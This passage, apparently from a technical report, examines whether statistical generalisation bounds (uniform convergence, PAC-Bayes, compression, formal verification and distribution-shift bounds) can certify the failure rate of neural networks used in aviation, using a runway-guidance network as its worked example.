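In their example, a few coordinates of each input carry a signal that reveals the correct label, +1 or −1. The other D coordinates are random noise, and D is much larger than the number of training examples m. A linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, is trained in a single pass. Afterwards, the signal contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise weights are a sum of the noise in all the training examples, so each training example's noise matches its own contribution to the weights, which adds about 32 more to its score.

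With D = 1,000m, the scores in favour of the correct label are roughly

- 36 on a training example (4 from the signal and 32 from the memorised noise)
- 4 on a new example, give or take 1, because new noise doesn't match the old
- −28 on a training example whose noise has been reversed in sign (4 − 32).

The classifier is thus right on all its training examples and nearly all new ones, but wrong on every example in the reversed copy of its training set. These errors do no harm in use, because the chance of meeting those exact inputs is practically zero.

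However, it prevents the proof from giving a useful bound. Noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a share δ of all possible datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every model. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, which is an ordinary training set for some other classifier. For any δ up to 1/4, there is some dataset for which the bound must cover both the original and its reversed copy. The classifier trained on the original has a true failure rate p close to 0 but a measured failure rate of 100% on the reversed copy, so the margin ε has to be close to 100%.

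This holds even if the family contains only classifiers that training actually produces and whose true error is tiny. Pruning the family further cannot help, because it contains no bad classifiers to remove.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in experiments with a neural network. They placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell them apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although they had the same distribution as the originals. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training examples.

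### How far the result reaches

The proof applies to bounds on the *absolute* difference between p and p̂. In the example, the classifier looks much worse on the reversed dataset than it really is, so the proof does not rule out a one-sided bound, which is enough for safety. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques bound both directions, and that making them one-sided is not trivial. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

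*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replied that one can apply the method to a stand-in for the original classifier. In the example with noise coordinates, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with only a few weights, for which classical bounds work well. If one can show that the stand-in and the original perform similarly on new data, the bound carries over to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain the original. For a safety case, the practical difficulty is showing that the two perform similarly. This is manageable in a constructed example, where the mathematician knows how the noise is distributed, but developers don't know the distribution of their flight data.

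Another fix is to consider only models with no training error. For these models p̂ is zero, so it can't be larger than p, and one-sided and two-sided bounds are equivalent. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) did this for linear models that fit noisy data exactly, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended it to a broad class of linear regression problems with normally distributed inputs. Uniform convergence can therefore explain why some models generalise despite fitting noise, but neither result gives an ε for a recurrent network and a file of recorded approaches.

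The puzzle remains despite these replies. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the random-label experiments and describes the same difficulty, that the learning algorithm generalises well even though it doesn't have a simple model class.

### Measures that rank models

Even if the bounds are too large to use directly, they might still show which of two networks generalises better. Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this in a large experimental comparison. As Kaindl and Kramer summarise, many measures based on norms and classification margins failed to predict how well networks generalised. The best predictors were measures of *sharpness*, which record how much a network's weights can be disturbed before its training error rises. The most successful of these scale the disturbance to the size of each weight.

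A measure can even be lower for the model that generalises worse. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) lists misunderstood generalisation bounds as a common pitfall, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. Zhang and colleagues had found a simple case on MNIST. Their model, which fitted the training labels exactly, had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

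Kaindl and Kramer suggest that sharpness-based measures could already help developers choose among candidate networks. That is reasonable, because a bad choice will show up in the test, but a measure that ranks networks correctly may still be unusable as a safety margin. Suppose three runway networks have generalisation gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 percentage points, and a measure assigns them values of 40, 300 and 9,000. These values rank the networks correctly, but none of them can be subtracted from a 5% limit. Squaring them or dividing them by a million would not change the ranking. Kaindl and Kramer mention a compression-based bound that ranked networks in rough agreement with their measured errors, although its values were orders of magnitude too large.

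The developers could try to convert the measure into percentage points by training many networks and plotting their gaps against it. The curve would then give an estimate for a new network, but the estimate could be too low, and the ranking doesn't limit how often or by how much. Even if the measure correlates well with the gap across thousands of networks, it may be useless for one type of network. To turn the estimate into a bound with a stated δ, the developers would need to know how far the gaps of networks like theirs can be from the curve. They would also need held-out data to measure the gaps, and with that data they could test the runway network directly and use the binomial bound.

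## How tight are the best bounds for neural networks?

With 50,000 independent training examples and δ = 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality supports the 5% limit only if the runway network can be described in 240 bits. The relative-entropy Chernoff bound is tighter when the failure rate is low, and at 0.8% it allows about 2,000 bits. The tightest training-data bounds are designed to fit within such an allowance by basing their margins on how much information training put into the network, which may be far less than the weights could store.

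### PAC-Bayes bounds

A *PAC-Bayes* bound measures that information as a distance between two probability distributions over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developers proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, they choose a *prior* P. Typically each weight follows a bell curve around its random starting value.
2. They train the network and choose a *posterior* Q, for instance a bell curve around each trained weight.
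3. They calculate the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P. It grows as training moves the weights further, or as the posterior pins them down more precisely.
4. They draw networks from Q and measure their average failure rate p̂_Q on the m training examples.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every posterior Q then satisfies

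kl(p̂_Q‖p_Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

Here p_Q is the average failure probability of networks drawn from Q. The lower-case kl is the same comparison of two biased coins as in the Chernoff bound. The upper limit on p_Q is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

The prior P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs; the only requirement is that it not depend on the m examples. A badly chosen P only makes this bound loose, whereas a wrong prior in the Bayesian calculations for software reliability can give a wrong answer.

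The proof resembles that of the Chernoff bound. For one network h fixed in advance, the average of e^(m·kl(p̂_h‖p_h)) over all datasets is at most 2√m. The same is true on average for networks drawn from P, because P was fixed before the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 2√m/δ for at most a share δ of datasets. For all other datasets, a standard inequality allows one to replace P with any Q by adding KL(Q‖P):

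average over Q of m·kl(p̂_h‖p_h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)

Since kl is convex, the kl between the two average rates is at most the average of the kl values between the individual rates, and dividing by m gives the bound. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the developers can choose Q after seeing the results.

Suppose training moves each of the runway network's 43,458 weights by 0.05, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight. Each weight then adds 0.05²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.125 to the divergence, for a total of about 5,430. If the noisy networks fail on 0.8% of 50,000 training examples, the upper limit on p_Q is 13%. Counting all 32-bit networks gave a margin of 310 percentage points for the same network and amount of data.

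*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a more common version of the bound, which adds √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)) to the training failure rate. This version follows from the kl version just as Hoeffding's inequality follows from Chernoff's, and it is looser for the same reason. In the example, it gives a bound of 24%.

Adding more noise to the weights reduces the divergence, but p̂_Q is low only if the network still works with that noise. A PAC-Bayes bound is therefore tight for networks that tolerate imprecise weights, which fits the observation that sharpness predicts generalisation better than norms do.

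### From a random network to a fixed one

The bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every input. On an aircraft, the same flight data could therefore produce different guidance on two occasions. Developers normally want to deploy the trained network at the centre of Q, and the bound doesn't cover it.

Engineers could deploy a majority vote of networks drawn from Q. The vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the networks are wrong, so its failure probability is at most 2p_Q, where p_Q is the average failure probability of the networks. This doubles the bound from 13% to 26%, and the aircraft's computer has to run many networks for each input.

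A simpler solution is to draw one network from Q and keep it. A variant of the theorem covers this case by replacing the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) with its value for the network drawn. In the runway example, that value would typically differ from the average by about 100 out of 5,430, so the bound stays near 13%. But δ now also covers the chance of an unlucky draw, and the developers can't keep drawing until they like the result. They must also accept a network with random noise in every weight.

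Bazinet and colleagues leave the trained network alone and certify it through a *surrogate*, a second model for which a tight bound exists. If the trained network is wrong on an input and the surrogate is right, their outputs must differ. Hence

p(network) ≤ p(surrogate) + P(outputs differ)

The developers can estimate the last term from unlabelled data. Suppose the surrogate's failure probability is at most 3%, and the two models disagree on 1% of 10,000 fresh unlabelled images. The Chernoff bound at δ = 0.00005 limits their disagreement to 1.5% of all images, so the trained network fails on at most 4.5%. If the surrogate's bound has the same δ, the combined result holds with 99.99% confidence.

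The method suits tasks where labels are expensive, such as judging images. It is of little use for the runway aid, whose labels come automatically from satellite navigation. Any runway approaches that the developers set aside to measure disagreement would already be labelled, so the developers could use them to test the trained network directly.

### Networks with short descriptions

A *compression bound* covers a single fixed network. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a code that assigns a string of bits to each possible network, with no string forming the beginning of another. If the trained network's string has b bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ either p is no larger than p̂ or

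kl(p̂‖p) ≤ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The proof divides δ unequally among the networks, giving a network with a b-bit description a share of 2^(−b). For a code of this kind, the shares add up to at most 1. Networks with shorter descriptions get larger shares, and so smaller margins, whereas the classical bounds for finite families give every network the same share.

Ordinary training doesn't produce short descriptions, but developers can shorten them by removing most of the connections or allowing only a few distinct values for the weights. They can also restrict training to a random *subspace*. The software generates a fixed random matrix from a published seed, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which the matrix converts into changes to all the weights. A list of 500 numbers with four bits each would use all 2,000 bits allowed for the runway network. An experiment would be needed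 to show whether a network trained this way still fails on only 0.8% of inputs.

Compression is attractive for aviation because developers often round the weights anyway to fit the network onto the aircraft's computer, and the bound applies to the rounded network. If they deploy exactly the network used to compute the bound, the guarantee covers it directly.

*Sample compression* describes a network by the training examples needed to reproduce it. Suppose running the training program on only 100 of the 50,000 windows would give exactly the same network. The other 49,900 then work like a test set, with a correction for the number of ways to choose the 100. Bazinet and colleagues' version of the theorem gives a margin of 8.6 percentage points at δ = 0.0001. If the network fails on 0.8% of the remaining windows, the kl version gives an upper limit of 3.4%.

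Developers can obtain such a network with an algorithm called Pick-To-Learn. It trains the network on a few examples, adds the example that the network handles worst to the training set, and repeats this until the network handles all the others well enough. Bazinet and colleagues describe it as very effective for deep networks. The bound depends on how many examples the algorithm uses, which developers can't know in advance.

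### Spending data on the prior

In PAC-Bayes, the divergence between prior and posterior usually accounts for most of the margin, because a random starting point is a poor guess at the trained weights. Developers can make a better guess by training a first network on part of the data and centring the prior on it. They then continue training on all the data and calculate the bound from the examples not used for the prior. The divergence falls because the weights move less from the prior's centre, but the bound divides it by a smaller number of examples.

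In the extreme case, the developers stop after the first stage, so the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the remaining examples are a test set. A bound with a *data-dependent prior* therefore falls between a training-data bound and a test-set bound. The closer it is to a test-set bound, the less the result shows about training-data bounds.

### Results since 2017

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave a non-vacuous bound after a run of vacuous results. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden neurons to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted a posterior distribution over its weights to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. With 55,000 training images and a divergence of 5,144 between the posterior and the prior, the bound on the failure probability was 16.1%. Randomising the weights raised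 the test error from 1.8% to 3.4%.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) combined PAC-Bayes with compression. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) trained networks directly on PAC-Bayes objectives and used half of the MNIST training images for the prior. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the exact binomial bound that the standard test set would give at the same δ if it had been used only once.

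| Work | Data and network | Training examples | δ | Bound | Measured error | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two classes, 600 hidden neurons | 55,000 | 0.035 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.05 | 46% | about 1% | 1.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet, MobileNet | 1.28 million | 0.05 | 96.5% | about 40% | 40.4% |
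| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional network | 60,000, half for the prior | 0.035 | 1.55% | about 1% | 1.2% |

The 1.55% bound would be small enough for many safety requirements, but most of the improvement comes from the data-dependent prior. If Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had stopped after training the prior and tested that network on the other 30,000 images, a measured error of 1% would have given a bound of about 1.1%.

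Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained networks in random subspaces and compressed them. At 95% confidence, their error bounds without a data-dependent prior were 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet. With a data-dependent prior, their ImageNet bound was 40.9%. Guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the title is fair if the aim is to explain why networks generalise at all, but a safety margin has to be much tighter.

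The values of δ in the table are 350 to 500 times as large as Dalla Corte's. The difference has little effect on these bounds, because the divergence outweighs the confidence term. At δ = 0.0001, Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% would hardly change, although estimating p̂_Q with the same confidence would require more random draws.

Language models have far more weights, but also far more training text. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about eight million web documents and treated each document as an independent example. With 95% confidence, the model's top guess for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) is wrong at most 96.4% of the time. A random guess among its roughly 50,000 tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time.

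*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), from the same group, treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This gives a much larger sample and non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Because tokens in a text are not independent, the paper bounds the average error of next-token predictions on contexts from the training text, over the random choice of the next token. The bound doesn't cover the error rate on new documents, let alone the rate of harmful or false answers.

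Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-based approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They found that the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as models and their training data grow together. This is encouraging, but the bound applies to the loss in predicting text, and a safety assessment would need a failure rate for a task.

In 2026, Bazinet and colleagues applied their surrogates to a small convolutional network on MNIST, to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They report much tighter bounds than those from earlier methods that work on an unmodified network, but the improvement requires the fresh unlabelled data.

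### Bounds from formal verification

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A verifier calculates with intervals instead of single numbers, so it can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. Researchers have used such proofs to support generalisation bounds in quite different ways.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use them to measure stability, the effect of replacing one training example. Uniform stability covers every possible dataset, whereas their method starts from the one the developers have. Their software follows training step by step and keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have taken if up to k training examples had been different. Running a test input through the network with these intervals then gives the largest possible change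 in the loss on that input.

A statistical step extends the result from one dataset to the distribution behind it. It takes a value for datasets at each distance k from the observed one, shrinks that value exponentially in k, and multiplies the largest result by a factor that depends on δ. With the default setting, the factor is 3.9 at δ = 0.05 and 9.7 at δ = 0.0001, so a smaller δ loosens the bound much more here than in PAC-Bayes.

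The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier stability bounds with valid proofs. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also tested a published approximation that replaces the proofs with numerical estimates. It repeatedly underestimated the true gap, so an engineer who used it as a safety margin would have subtracted too little.

Their main theorem limits the *expected* gap, averaged over all the training sets the developers might have drawn. A safety assessment needs the gap of the one network that will fly. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for this in an appendix and call it considerably looser. Its main term is

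γ · (1 + √(2m·ln(1/δ)))

where γ is the largest possible change in the loss on any input if all m training examples were different. For 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 56, so γ has to be below 0.0009 to keep this term under 0.05. A network that changes so little when all its training data change can hardly have learned anything from them.

The certified networks were also small. They had one to five hidden layers of 4 to 32 neurons, and the bounds became looser with more layers. Most were trained on 500 examples. For MNIST, the inputs were 50 summary values per image, and a typical network had about 850 weights. In the ImageNet and language model experiments, only a small final classifier went through certified training, on top of a large network with frozen weights. In this setup, the method also requires that the frozen network was not trained on the same examples.

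Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, tighten a test-set bound by using a region of inputs where a verifier has shown that the network makes no errors. Only inputs outside that region can cause failures, so the margin should be smaller. If the region contains a share v of all inputs, their formula divides Hoeffding's margin by roughly √(1 + v) for realistic test sizes. If half of the runway network's inputs came from a verified region, the one-sided margin for 7,284 test inputs would fall from 2.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

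Walker and Lomuscio also report much larger reductions in the margin from a calculation without a closed formula. In their example with 100 test inputs, verifying 21% of the inputs halves the margin, whereas the closed formula gives a reduction of only 9%. The larger reduction seems to be a mistake, because the calculation compares the overall failure probability with the failure rate outside the verified region, which is naturally higher. A table in the same paper also overstates how many more test inputs are needed to halve the margin. It gives an increase of 4,300%, but by Hoeffding's inequality the increase is 300%.

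Verification barely improves the exact binomial bound. For 58 failures in 7,284 inputs, verifying half of the inputs would lower the upper limit of 1.26% by less than 0.01 percentage points. Verification shows that failures are confined to part of the input space, but the exact bound already accounts for their rarity. The developers would also need data to estimate v. Walker and Lomuscio leave practical application to future work and verify no network, so their paper doesn't establish what size of network the method can handle.

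Verification is more powerful when it covers the whole input space. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from Collins Aerospace that does this. Engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Where a proof fails, they collect or generate more data and divide the region further. If every proof succeeds, the result needs no δ and holds for any distribution of operational inputs within the verified space.

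Clavière restricts the method to networks that approximate functions with few, well-defined and bounded inputs. He describes a demonstration on an avionics function, but the summary of his talk doesn't give the network's size. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, in which a network replaces large lookup tables, is a natural candidate. Engineers can check the network against the tables because they contain the correct answers.

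The runway network takes 600 numbers at a time. Even splitting the range of each in half would produce about 10^180 regions. In their joint report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) likewise concluded that formal tools need to scale better, especially for models with many inputs. A more basic difficulty is that the network's inputs don't determine the correct answer. The helicopter's position in ten seconds also depends on gusts and on what the pilot does next, so there is no function to verify the network against.

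### The same data in a test set

Even a non-vacuous bound should be compared with the simplest alternative, a bound from held-out test data. Suppose the developers have 50,000 independent examples and set aside 10,000 for testing. If the network fails on 0.8% of the test examples, the exact binomial bound on its failure rate at δ = 0.0001 is 1.2%. To match this with a PAC-Bayes bound on all 50,000 examples and the same observed failure rate, the divergence could be at most about 21 nats, or 30 bits, fewer than it takes to store one 32-bit weight.

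The comparison is especially simple if there are no failures. Holding out a share s of the data gives a better bound than a compression bound on all the data unless

b·ln 2 < ln(1/δ) · (1/s − 1)

At δ = 0.0001, the description must be shorter than 13 bits if half of the data goes into the test set, and shorter than 53 bits if a fifth does. The total amount of data cancels out, so the condition is the same for a million examples as for a thousand.

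This assumes that the network performs equally well with less training data. For large datasets, the loss of accuracy is usually small. If the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of training examples, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on MNIST, training on 40,000 examples instead of 50,000 raises it from 0.8% to about 0.88%. Dziugaite and Roy's random weights raised the error far more, almost doubling it.

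On small datasets, holding out examples for a test-set bound may noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. Langford's tutorial compared the two kinds of bound on decision trees. The test-set bound used a fifth of the data, while the training-data bound used all of it and depended on the length of the tree's description. The training-data bound was sometimes better on the smallest datasets. However, networks normally lack the short descriptions that decision trees have.

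In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied bounds for tiny datasets, such as those with 30 examples. They used artificial one-dimensional tasks so that they could optimise the prior and even the form of the bound, which is about the most favourable setting one could construct for PAC-Bayes. The resulting bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but looser than the tightest test-set bounds.

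*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) is more favourable. It compares PAC-Bayes bounds with test-set bounds on four classification datasets and finds both reasonably close to the measured error. When data were scarce, holding out a test set made the networks clearly worse, while the PAC-Bayes networks could learn from every example. Neither approach can certify a low error rate from very few examples, though. At δ = 0.0001, even 100 test inputs without a failure leave an upper limit of 8.8% on the error rate, and a training-data bound on 100 examples can't be much lower.

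### Training-data bounds in certification

The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, selected several generalisation bounds that seemed applicable and tried them first on miniature models with small datasets. It then applied the bounds to speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection and ACAS Xu.

The consortium obtained precise bounds on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks, but its bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so the consortium warns against generalising from one method. It recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and *conformal prediction*, which attaches to each output a set or range of values meant to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. EASA has not adopted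 these conclusions as its own position.

The consortium judged formal methods unsuitable for showing that a training algorithm is stable, because it thought such an algorithm was probably still too large for them. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker have since used formal methods to show this for networks with at most five narrow hidden layers. This is progress since 2024, but their bounds became looser with more layers, and the runway network applies its two GRU layers 60 times to each window.

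The best argument for training-data bounds in certification is that developers can train, look at the result and train again without collecting fresh data, because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once. This matters most where examples are hard to collect, such as those of rare emergencies. The advantage is limited to choices that the prior already covers, so developers who change the architecture or the noise level of the prior after seeing the results have to account for those choices too.

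The argument weakens if the applicant also has to meet EASA's Objective LM-14, which requires verifying the bound on the test set. The applicant then needs a test set anyway, and the test set alone gives a tighter bound. If an independent body holds the test set and reports only whether the network passed, it can also allow repeated attempts with a modest loss of margin.

Training data are also less likely than test data to satisfy the assumptions. Developers often add examples of rare or difficult conditions, create altered copies of images, and remove recordings that confuse the network. These are sensible ways to train, but the examples are then no longer an independent sample from the operating conditions. With a separate test set, developers can train on whatever they like and need only keep the test data representative.

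Dependence between examples makes the problem worse, because each approach counts as only one observation. About 330 test approaches were enough to support the 5% limit, but a PAC-Bayes bound on 330 training approaches would exceed 5% even with a divergence of zero. With ten times as many training approaches, the bound would stay within 5% only if the divergence were at most about 79 nats (114 bits).

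For a test-set bound, an assessor would mainly have to check that nobody used the test data during development. For a training-data bound, the assessor would have to check that the developers fixed the prior or the code beforehand, that they calculated the divergence correctly, and that the bound covers the network on the aircraft rather than a randomised or compressed version of it.

The most plausible use is for a small trainable part on top of a frozen network. Suppose the developers of the runway network train everything except its 130-weight output layer on simulated flights, freeze those weights, and then fit the output layer to 50,000 independent windows from real flights. At eight bits per weight, the output layer takes 1,040 bits to describe. If its training failure rate is 0.8%, its failure probability is at most 3.4% at δ = 0.0001, which meets the 5% limit without a test set. Holding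 out 10,000 of the same windows for testing would lower the bound to 1.2%, provided the output layer did as well when fitted to the other 40,000, as it probably would with only 130 weights.

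## How much should be allowed for operation that differs from the test data?

Every bound so far, from Hoeffding's inequality to PAC-Bayes, limits p, the failure probability on inputs from the same source as the data. The shift allowance Δ has to cover the difference between p and p_op, the failure probability in use.

The image network with about 58 failures in 7,284 inputs shows how large that distance can be. In its invented table, the three rarest groups of conditions, all at dusk or night with poor visibility, make up 6% of the inputs. Suppose each of them rises to 10% in operation and the other three groups shrink in proportion. The common groups have an average failure rate of 0.64%, so the new overall rate is

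0.7 × 0.64% + 0.1 × (2.5% + 3.1% + 4.8%) ≈ 1.5%

On the test set the rate was 0.80%, and the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.0001 put p at no more than 1.26%. The rate in operation is above that limit, although the network is the same and the bound is valid. Dalla Corte presents ε as the allowance for a model's loss of performance in use, but here it is too small because it covers only chance variation in the test sample.

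With a hundred times as many test inputs from the old mix and the same failure rate, the bound would fall to 0.84%, even further below 1.5%. Hoeffding's looser limit of 3.4% covers the change only by accident, because its extra width is unrelated to the weather.

### Bounds on the effect of a shift

If we assume nothing about how operation differs from the test, Δ could be almost 100%, because the network might fail on every new input. Each known bound rules this out with a different assumption.

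The *total-variation bound* uses the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases, where a case is an input together with its correct output. The network's failures are one such set, so

p_op ≤ p + TV

where TV is the total-variation distance. If only the mix of groups changes, TV is the combined increase of the groups that grew, which is 23.8 percentage points in the example. Together with the exact bound on p, this gives a limit of 25%. The limit is so high because it assumes that the network fails on every additional input from the rare groups. For p_op to stay within 5%, TV could be at most 3.7 points.

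Developers can measure TV for a short list of groups by counting inputs, but they can't do this for the runway network's full inputs of 600 numbers. If helicopters in service only met inputs from a fixed library of a trillion, all drawn from a continuous test distribution, TV would be 100%, because such a distribution gives any finite list a probability of zero. Yet a sample of 10,000 inputs from the library would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look exactly like test data. Developers therefore can't use any realistic sample to put an upper limit on TV without further assumptions.

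A *density-ratio bound* assumes that no kind of case is more than Γ times as common in operation as in the test data. Each kind of failure is then at most Γ times as common too, and adding them up gives

p_op ≤ Γ · p

Night with less than 1 km of visibility goes from 1.3% of inputs to 10%, so Γ is 7.6 and the bound on the failure rate is 9.6%, which is still above the 5% limit. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much change is acceptable. With p at most 1.26%, the failure rate stays within the limit as long as no kind of case becomes more than about four times as common. A flight operations expert can judge this requirement more easily than a total-variation distance. The allowance needed for a given change also shrinks as the network improves, since doubling a very low failure rate adds few failures. But Γ is infinite if operation includes a condition that never occurred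 in the test data, and developers can check Γ only for conditions they have thought to list.

If only the mix of listed groups changes, p_op cannot exceed the failure probability of the worst group. In the example, the worst group's measured rate is 4.8%. Any mix would stay within 5% if that rate were exact, but the binomial bound for the group's 96 examples is 19%. This is a good reason to collect extra data from rare groups, because a proven limit of 5% in every group would remove the need for an allowance for changes in the mix. Under Dalla Corte's local limit of 7.5%, a winter spent mostly in critical conditions could exceed the overall limit even if every group met the local one.

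When the developers know the new mix, they can *reweight* the test results with the new shares, as in stratified sampling. This gives the 1.5% above. The result relies heavily on the 451 examples in the rare groups, so Hoeffding's margin rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points and the limit is 5.3%, slightly too high. A bound that takes the low failure rates into account would be tighter. Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. The developers can easily count the shares in operation without labels, but they need labelled data to check the rates.

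*A theory of learning from different domains*, published by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues in 2010, has a bound for cases where developers have plenty of unlabelled data from operation. For classifiers with two classes, it is

p_op ≤ p + D + λ

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree on test inputs and how often they disagree on operational inputs. Estimating D from a sample requires no labels, but it does require a correction for the size of the family. If the VC dimension equals the runway network's number of weights and each source provides 50,000 unlabelled inputs, the correction alone is about 1,800 percentage points.

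The term λ is the lowest sum of failure probability on test data and failure probability in operation that any single model in the family can achieve. It is large if the same input needs different answers in the two settings, and estimating it requires labels from operation. Many treatments of domain adaptation assume it is small.

Dalla Corte's method assumes that the relationship between the flight data and the aircraft's later position does not change over time. The runway aid may itself change that relationship, because the later position depends partly on the pilot. The training recordings necessarily come from pilots who flew without the aid. Once the aid shows pilots a correction, they may turn towards the centreline earlier, and the same twelve seconds of flight data will then lead to a different position.

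| Bound | What the developers must assume | Can they check it? | Limit on p_op in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The two distributions differ by at most a stated amount | Only for listed groups | 25% |
| Density ratio | No kind of case becomes more than Γ times as common | Only for listed groups | 9.6% |
| Reweighting | Failure rates within groups stay the same | Shares without labels, rates only with them | 5.3% |
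| Domain adaptation | One model in the family could do well in both settings | Not without labels from operation | above 100% |

The developers need no allowance for a changed mix of inputs if they can check the network on every possible input and correct its errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes dividing each input into a limited number of steps, running the network on every combination, and comparing each output with a formal reference such as a decision table. A small lookup table corrects the deviations, which makes the generalisation gap exactly zero for all valid inputs on the grid, whichever of them occur in service. Like formal verification of a whole input space, the method needs a reference with the correct answers and a small number of inputs, so it doesn't suit the runway network.

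### Drops that researchers have measured

Theory gives either very wide limits or assumptions that are hard to check, so measured changes in performance are useful. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

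Much of the ImageNet drop came from a detail of how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had asked people whether each candidate image showed the object named in its label. When they kept only the images on which most people agreed, the drop disappeared. In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in these judgements had made the new images harder than intended. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, so a flaw in data collection that experts had overlooked accounted for about eight points of accuracy.

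*WILDS*, published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, is a collection of datasets that include the kinds of changes in data that occur in real use. One task is to detect tumours in images of tissue. A network was right on 93.2% of new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on 70.3% of images from another hospital, which means its error rate more than quadrupled.

| Test | What changed | Rise in error | Hoeffding margin for the original test, δ = 0.0001 |
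|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New photographs, same procedure | 11–14 points | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, same procedure | 3–15 points | 2.2 points |
| Tumour detection in WILDS | Another hospital | 23 points | 1.2 points |

The margins in the last column assume independent examples, so they are too narrow for the tissue images, many of which come from the same slide. Even so, the change in conditions lowered accuracy by far more than sampling error could explain in every case except the smallest CIFAR-10 drop.

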